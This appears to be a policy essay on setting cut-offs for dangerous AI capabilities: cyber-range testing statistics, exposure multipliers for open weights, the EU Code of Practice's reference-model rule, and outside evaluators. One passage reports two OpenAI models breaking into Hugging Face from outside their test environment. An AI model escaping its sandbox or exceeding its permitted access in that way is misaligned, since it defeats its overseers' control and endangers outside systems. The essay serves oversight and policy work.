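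Twenty-nine failures in a row would be enough to clear that model, but a model with a true success rate of 6.4% would fail 29 times in a row only 15% of the time. Testers would need roughly 400 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 10%. At the $85 AISI paid for a run of Opus, those runs would cost about $34,000, which is little compared with the cost of almost anything else a frontier developer does.

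Extra data eventually add little value. Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated the value of validating a formula that predicts death after a heart attack in the United States. At a cut-off of 2%, a study of 1,000 patients would provide the equivalent of 806 additional correct detections a year across the country, but going beyond about 4,000 patients would add little. These figures depend on there being hundreds of thousands of heart attacks a year. An AI regulator makes only a few decisions about each family of models, so extra testing is justified only if the stakes of each decision are high enough.

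### One cut-off to clear a model and another to require safeguards

A single cut-off forces a decision even when a better test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) addresses this problem by using two cut-offs. It recommends that doctors leave patients below the lower level of risk alone, treat those above the upper level immediately, and test only those in between.

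The levels depend on the test. Write *M* for the cost of a miss, *F* for the cost of a false alarm and *T* for the cost of the test. *Se* is the share of dangerous models it catches, and *Sp* the share of harmless ones it clears. Testing is the cheapest option between

lower level = (*T* + (1 − *Sp*) × *F*) / (*Se* × *M* + (1 − *Sp*) × *F*)

upper level = (*Sp* × *F* − *T*) / (*Sp* × *F* + (1 − *Se*) × *M*)

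Suppose a fuller test, perhaps a range with active defenders, correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, and costs a twentieth as much as a false alarm. With a 9 to 1 ratio, the regulator should use it when the risk is between 1.8% and 47%, which corresponds to scores from 14 to 62 in family B. If the test cost six times as much, the scores would run from 26 to 55. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this method leads to too little testing when a test gives a graded result but doctors treat it as a yes or no. Cyber ranges also give graded results, since testers can count the steps a model completes.

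The EU may move towards something similar. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, suggest in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In their cyber example, the first test shows the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws by itself, but one that succeeds may still be unable to. However, failing a first test can rule out danger only if an attacker needs the skill it measures. For example, Kimi K3 never built a full exploit on ExploitBench, yet it completed The Last Ones once.

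A regulator can use confidence bounds to set the two levels for a model's own results on the range. With a limit of 10%, it clears a model when the upper bound on the model's success rate is below 10% and requires safeguards when the lower bound is above 10%. With one-sided 95% bounds, four completions in ten runs are enough to require safeguards, but ten runs are too few to clear a model, even with no completions. Of the models AISI ran ten times, the newer Mythos Preview, with six completions, would need safeguards. GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each had fewer than four and would need more runs.

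Anterola and colleagues also base their proposed trigger on a lower bound, but they compare it with zero, so a single completion is enough to set it off. Their rule is far stricter than one with a 10% limit, even though both use the same ten runs.

### The same model under different release conditions

Two equally capable models can need different cut-offs if only one has published weights. A company can restrict or shut down a model that it hosts, but not copies of published weights, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes.

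Anterola and colleagues represent the difference with an exposure multiplier, which scales the additional harm they estimate for a model with a public interface. They build it from five quantities:

exposure = access × capability kept × throughput × chance of escaping detection + leakage

If the loss from a miss rises in proportion to exposure and the loss from a false alarm stays the same, the 9 to 1 ratio becomes 9 × exposure to 1. The table uses the corrected formula for family B with the multipliers for attacks such as ransomware against large companies.

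| Release | Exposure | Risk cut-off | Score cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 5.3% | 27 |
| Public interface | 1 | 10% | 36 |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.55 | 17% | 44 |
| Trusted customers only | 0.009 | 93% | 95 |

These multipliers have very little support. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors", and nobody has measured how often identity checks, monitoring or filters fail. The multiplier of 2 for open weights is the same for every kind of attacker, from petty fraudsters to states. If the true figure were 10, the cut-off would be 7 instead of 27, and if it were 1.2, the cut-off would be 34. For trusted access, Anterola and colleagues' own values range from 0.001 for unskilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Using 0.09 would lower the last cut-off in the table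 from 95 to 66.

The table's ordering is more believable than its numbers, which Anterola and colleagues treat as targets for auditors. Their central estimate is that a developer with a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public interface's level to keep additional harm below $1 billion a year. They don't claim that any existing scheme achieves this.

The best argument against a lower cut-off for open weights is that a release may add little to what attackers already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if a model only repeats abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. This is a fair reason to raise the cut-off when an equally capable open model is already available, but a weaker one when the existing model is hosted with working safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also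 warns that small additions to risk can accumulate, which could happen across a series of releases that each look harmless compared with the one before.

A model's cut-off can change when its form of release changes, even if the model stays the same. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of opening access to the model. By the multipliers above, publishing them would have nearly halved the acceptable risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests when the form of release changes. Testers who know that the weights will be published should use the lower cut-off from the start.

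### Can anyone put a price on catastrophe?

The obvious objection is that this arithmetic suits unnecessary operations but not a pandemic. Nobody knows even roughly how much harm an engineered pandemic would do, most of the people it would hurt don't profit from the model, and many people think it wrong to trade lives against a developer's delays. The test also stops affecting the decision once a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a false alarm, because the corrected formula then puts safeguards on every model in family B, even one that scores zero.

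More testing can't always make a new cut-off workable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts out undecided about whether a harm rate is at a worrying level or half that. If the worrying level is 1%, the regulator needs 915 independent trials without any harm before approving the model. If it is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097, which would cost about $7.8 million at $85 per trial.

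Any cut-off implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A regulator who acts at a 10% probability treats a miss as nine times as bad, and stating that ratio lets other people object to it. The regulator can also use a range of ratios. Riley and colleagues recommend agreeing on a range of cut-offs with experts and patients before the analysis. If a model needs safeguards whether a miss is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, nobody has to settle which ratio is right.

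Kaur also offers a partial solution to the sample size problem, which is to use tests that better distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds 90% of the time with a model known to have the dangerous ability and 10% of the time with one known to lack it. If the team's campaign against a new model fails, the odds that the model has the ability drop by a factor of nine. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team writes. This approach requires a suitable dangerous model for comparison, and one from a different family may respond differently to the same attackers.

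Naming a price is much less convincing for biological weapons than for cybercrime, because there are no incident data to correct a bad guess. The precautionary alternative is to require safeguards until the developer has shown that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Mougan and colleagues note that the precautionary principle is binding in EU law, and they interpret it as favouring continued testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Anterola and colleagues' trigger for cyberattacks is similarly precautionary, since they would keep it even if their dollar estimates changed.

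Precaution also has drawbacks. Withholding a model that can find software flaws deprives defenders of help in fixing them, and a rule requiring proof of safety against very rare harms would block every release, since nobody can supply that proof. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate. The case for precaution is strongest when a release is irreversible, the harm could be enormous and delay does little harm, as when a developer is considering publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. For a hosted model with a possible cyber risk, where the developer can tighten safeguards later, an explicit cost ratio with a modest margin is the better rule.

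## Rules for relying on evidence from another developer's model

In the examples so far, a regulator chose the cut-off. In practice the developer often chooses it, and a higher cut-off saves the developer time and money. Rules can limit when a developer may rely on evidence from a different model instead of fully testing its own. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains such a rule.

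The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu aren't on the list of signatories, so they would have to show compliance another way.

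### Safe reference models

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, let a developer do less outside testing and reporting if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model can serve as the reference for a risk if:

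1. It went on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer that wants to rely on it has "sufficient visibility" into features such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable.

"Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place, so a reference model can be very capable. Under the date rule, models that never went through the Code's assessment can also qualify. Claude Opus 4 was already on the market in July 2025, with Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for biology. Anthropic could presumably use it as a reference for a later model with equally good safeguards.

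The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on all relevant light-weight benchmarks. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

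Two unofficial web copies, by Zacherl (*Code of Practice*, 2025) and the Future of Life Institute, require the benchmarks to cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, which is stricter than the official wording. But Zacherl, who helped lead the drafting, tells readers to treat the official PDF as authoritative. The stricter wording would be better, because it would stop a developer from arguing that a general index with almost no hacking in it is "relevant" to cyberattacks.

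If the reference model loses its status, the new model's developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped. The new model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime. Six months may be reasonable for a hosted model, but it is far too long for an open-weight one because nobody can recall the weights after release.

### What the status saves a developer

| Usual duty | What changes |
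|---|---|
| Have qualified outside evaluators test the model | No longer applies to that risk |
| After release, give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No longer applies to that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, for the company's most capable models | No longer applies if the model has the status for every identified risk |
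| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | No longer applies |

The developer still has to evaluate the model itself, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. The requirements it can skip are mostly for outside scrutiny. Skipping them saves effort when the new model is a small revision of the old one. But outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice a difference that the developer has missed, and the status lets the developer go without them based on its own judgement that there is no difference.

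### Does a lower score mean a lower risk?

The benchmark condition treats the reference model's score as a cut-off. It works only if the same score means the same risk in both models. Suppose the reference comes from the invented family A and scores 50, which means an 11.9% chance of completing the range. A model from family B scores 48, so it passes. The corrected formula gives it a 22% chance, nearly twice the reference's. It would have to score 38.5 or lower to be no more dangerous than the reference.

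The result of a comparison also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. A developer that compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 only on CAISI's hacking puzzles would have found Mythos Preview no more capable and missed its large lead in writing exploits. Adding the exploit benchmark would have shown the difference, but under the Code the developer decides which benchmarks are relevant.

The condition on known differences is meant to catch what the scores miss. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the developer has to declare that it knows of no mechanism that works differently in the two models. A developer that compares two of its own models can say a lot about this, because it knows whether it changed the training mix or added tools, but it may not know what the changes did. For example, extra reinforcement learning might have made the new model better at keeping a long plan going, and the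 surest way to find out is to test the model on a range. The condition also gives developers a mild incentive not to look for differences, since a difference counts only once the developer knows about it or has some other reason to suspect a higher risk.

The Code partly offsets this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information about the reference model. It gives no figure. If two models each score 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 5 points and the difference between them has one of 7. To be 95% sure that the new model is no better at such tasks, the developer would need it to score about 12 points lower. With 1,000 tasks, about 4 points would do. (The gap can be smaller if both models attempt the same tasks.)

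Requiring the new model to score no higher than the other developer's model on any benchmark is also stricter than it looks. If the two models are equally capable and the developer compares them on five benchmarks with independent errors, the new model has only about a 3% chance of meeting this requirement. The rule therefore needs some tolerance, but a developer could easily choose one that suits it.

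Neither calculation covers the possibility that the same score means a different risk for another developer's model. A more helpful part of the Code requires developers, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to use a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Leaving out one developer at a time would measure that accuracy. In the invented example with five developers, the actual risk for a sixth could be as high as 33% when the predicted risk is 10%. Allowing for that would take a margin of about 19 points on family A's scale.

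Small allowances can also add up. The appendix does not clearly stop a model that passed by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one, as long as it has completed the rest of the assessment. If each of five successive models in family A scored 2 points more than the one before, a developer might fairly call every step minor, but the chance of completing the range would have risen from 10% to 20%. A simple remedy would be to compare every model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

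### Why the rule mostly stays inside one company

Under the Code, a developer automatically has enough visibility into its own models. It has enough visibility into another company's model if it has all the information needed to do the full risk assessment itself, including the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have that information about each other's models. The Code allows for some other cases, but a developer that knows less about the reference model has to use a wider margin.

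Open weights don't remove the obstacle. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but the weights don't show what Zhipu trained it on. A model released after July 2025 also needs a completed assessment and a report to the AI Office before anyone can use it as a reference. The most likely exception is a company that builds on a partner's model with the partner's full cooperation.

This restriction is sensible because no one knows much about whether thresholds carry over between developers. It favours established companies, which can cite their older models, while a newcomer has to do all the testing. But existing evidence is also least informative about a newcomer's first model.

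The Code's rule on theft is looser. Developers normally have to protect their models' weights from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. The open-weight model can be another developer's, and the exemption has no visibility condition. The rationale is that thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can download for free. That holds only if the stolen model is worse at everything dangerous. DeepSeek V4 Pro's science results showed that a model that is inferior overall can still be better in one field, which could be the one a weapons project needs.

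### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now check such claims. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

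By early December there was no sign of published guidance on the reference-model rule, or of a company publicly relying on it. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a detailed legal interpretation of a different part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Similar guidance on reference models would be useful, especially on the size of the safety margin. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody uses the rule, because a developer would invoke it in its report to the AI Office and need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under it.

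The Office also depends on developers to report problems with a reference model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes an incident in which two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. OpenAI confirmed the incident in July. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Such an incident could be a good reason to stop treating a model as safe, but only if the people relying on that model hear about the incident.

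### Using a rival's model as a warning

Developers also make relative capability assessments outside the EU's rule, by testing a new model against an already assessed one. For example, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own o3, and the comparison supported placing gpt-oss below the threshold.

Comparisons with rivals' models can also be a reason to presume that a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from a nonprofit evaluator, ties a biological risk tier to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all added safeguards as a precaution. A developer using the template would presume that its own model has reached the tier if it performs similarly to those three on biological benchmarks, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise.

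This template rightly requires much less knowledge of the other model than the EU's rule does. If the same score means less danger in the new model, the developer adds safeguards it didn't need and can remove them after a proper test. But a developer using the template accepts as much doubt as the other companies did, and the template doesn't specify whether a model has to match all three or only the weakest. It also misses models that are dangerous at a lower score. It is still a good default for a developer that can't afford an uplift trial.

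### When a rival has already released something similar

A rival's model can also be a reason for a developer to reduce its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI accounts for other companies' behaviour through "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if it confirms that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

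The case for such a clause is that safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind and Anthropic acknowledge that their precautions depend partly on what other developers do. The case against it is that each company may use another's weak safeguards to justify weakening its own. Anterola and colleagues think this is more likely when thresholds are hard to compare or audit.

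The clause is also open to a statistical objection, because a company using it has to decide that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, which means applying a threshold from one model family to another. Overrating GLM-5.2 was a cautious mistake in the earlier sections, but it would be reckless here. A developer with a model like Opus 4.6 could see that GLM-5.2 scores the same on short tasks, conclude that the same ability was already free to download, and drop safeguards that were still preventing attacks. The developer should have to show that the two models perform equally on the reference outcome before it relaxes any safeguards.

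### A common floor for cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues want to replace some of these comparisons with the same minimum threshold for every company and a shared way to measure it. Companies could set stricter thresholds. Outsiders could use the minimum to compare and audit companies now, and a regulator could enforce it later if one had the power. They cite METR's count, in which only nine of twelve company safety policies had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting deployment.

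For cyber risk, the floor is the range-based cut-off described earlier. A model meets it by fully completing The Last Ones at least once with a fixed token budget and a fixed test harness (the software through which the model acts).

The statistical wording needs more care. Anterola and colleagues require a lower confidence bound above zero, which a single success always satisfies if the method is exact, however many failures come with it. For one completion in *n* runs, the one-sided 95% bound is

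lower bound = 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*)

which is 0.5% for 10 runs and 0.005% for 1,000. The confidence bound therefore adds nothing to the simpler rule that one completion is enough. The simpler rule is easy to defend, since a model is very unlikely to get through a 32-step attack by luck if it lacks the skills.

But whether a model triggers a one-completion rule depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 10% chance of triggering the floor in 10 runs and a 63% chance in 100. A developer that wanted to avoid the floor would do as few runs as possible. The floor should therefore specify the number of runs, as it already specifies the budget and harness.

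A regulator that cares about the success rate could require the lower bound on that rate to be above a level such as 1%. A model would then need two completions in ten runs to trigger the floor, so Kimi K3, with one, would no longer trigger it. Showing that a model's rate is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $25,000 at the price per run of AISI's tests of Opus.

Using the same harness for every model may also favor one developer's models over another's. Testers could let each developer nominate a second harness and count a task as completed if the model completes it in either one. This would make the floor slightly stricter, but an attacker would also use whichever harness worked best.

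### Who can supply the evidence

Somebody has to run the new family's models on the range or in the trial, and their developer is in the best position to do it. It has versions without safeguards, knows how to get the best performance from its models and can pay for the computing. But it also has the most to gain from a reassuring result.

This matters even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model completes the range 10% of the time, and its developer does three batches of ten runs, changing the set-up slightly each time. There is a 72% chance that at least one batch has no completions, and the team may sincerely believe that this batch had the right set-up.

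Government institutes have no commercial stake, and they can test many companies' models in the same way, which no developer can easily do with its rivals' models. But they may have national loyalties, and they don't always get enough access, as with Kimi K3. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter noted, in a statement that Zacherl reproduces, that the UK's AISI has no regulation to enforce. The EU's AI Office does, and 高 reports that it can evaluate models itself and demand access to them. In the same statement, the drafters urged the EU to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people.

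Signatories must send the AI Office all the evaluation results that matter for understanding a model's risks, along with a description of how they ran the tests. The Office could therefore compare several developers' models using information that the developers don't have about each other. If it asked them all to run a few of the same tests, it could check how well a predictor built on some developers' models works on the rest.

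Since October 2026, a few outside evaluators have also worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

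METR is on both lists. It may therefore see differences between Claude and GPT models that neither company could see alone, which is the kind of knowledge the EU's visibility condition requires. However, its confidentiality terms may not let it combine what it learns from the two companies. The comparison with banking is also limited, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can impose penalties, while METR is a nonprofit that needs a company's permission to examine its models.

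### Who may raise a cut-off

Under the Code, developers set and revise their own risk thresholds. A developer that raises one has to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of adopting it. The developer doesn't need approval first, and although the Office can object afterwards, the developer may already have released a model under the new threshold by then.

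Cut-offs should be easier to lower than to raise. Anyone with credible evidence that a model family is more dangerous than its scores indicate should be able to get its cut-off lowered quickly, at least temporarily. Raising a cut-off should require results that someone with no stake in the release has produced or reproduced. The developer could supply data and argue its case, but shouldn't have the final say.

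Advance registration would make this easier to enforce. Before the first run, the developer or institute would file the model versions, the range, the token budget, the harness, the number of runs and the stopping rule. It would also file the existing formula's predictions, the method for updating it, including any prior, and seemingly minor details such as how to treat a run interrupted by an infrastructure fault. The results could then raise the cut-off only by the filed method. CAISI did part of this when it committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro.

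Anthropic no longer names decisive evaluations in advance because AI changes too fast, and the same reason applies here. Testers may discover halfway through that a model is exploiting a bug in the cyber range, or that a new kind of agent software doubles its performance. They should be free to depart from the plan immediately if the change leads to more caution. If the change would raise the cut-off, they can register a new plan and collect fresh results, which for a cyber range may take only a few days and a few thousand dollars.
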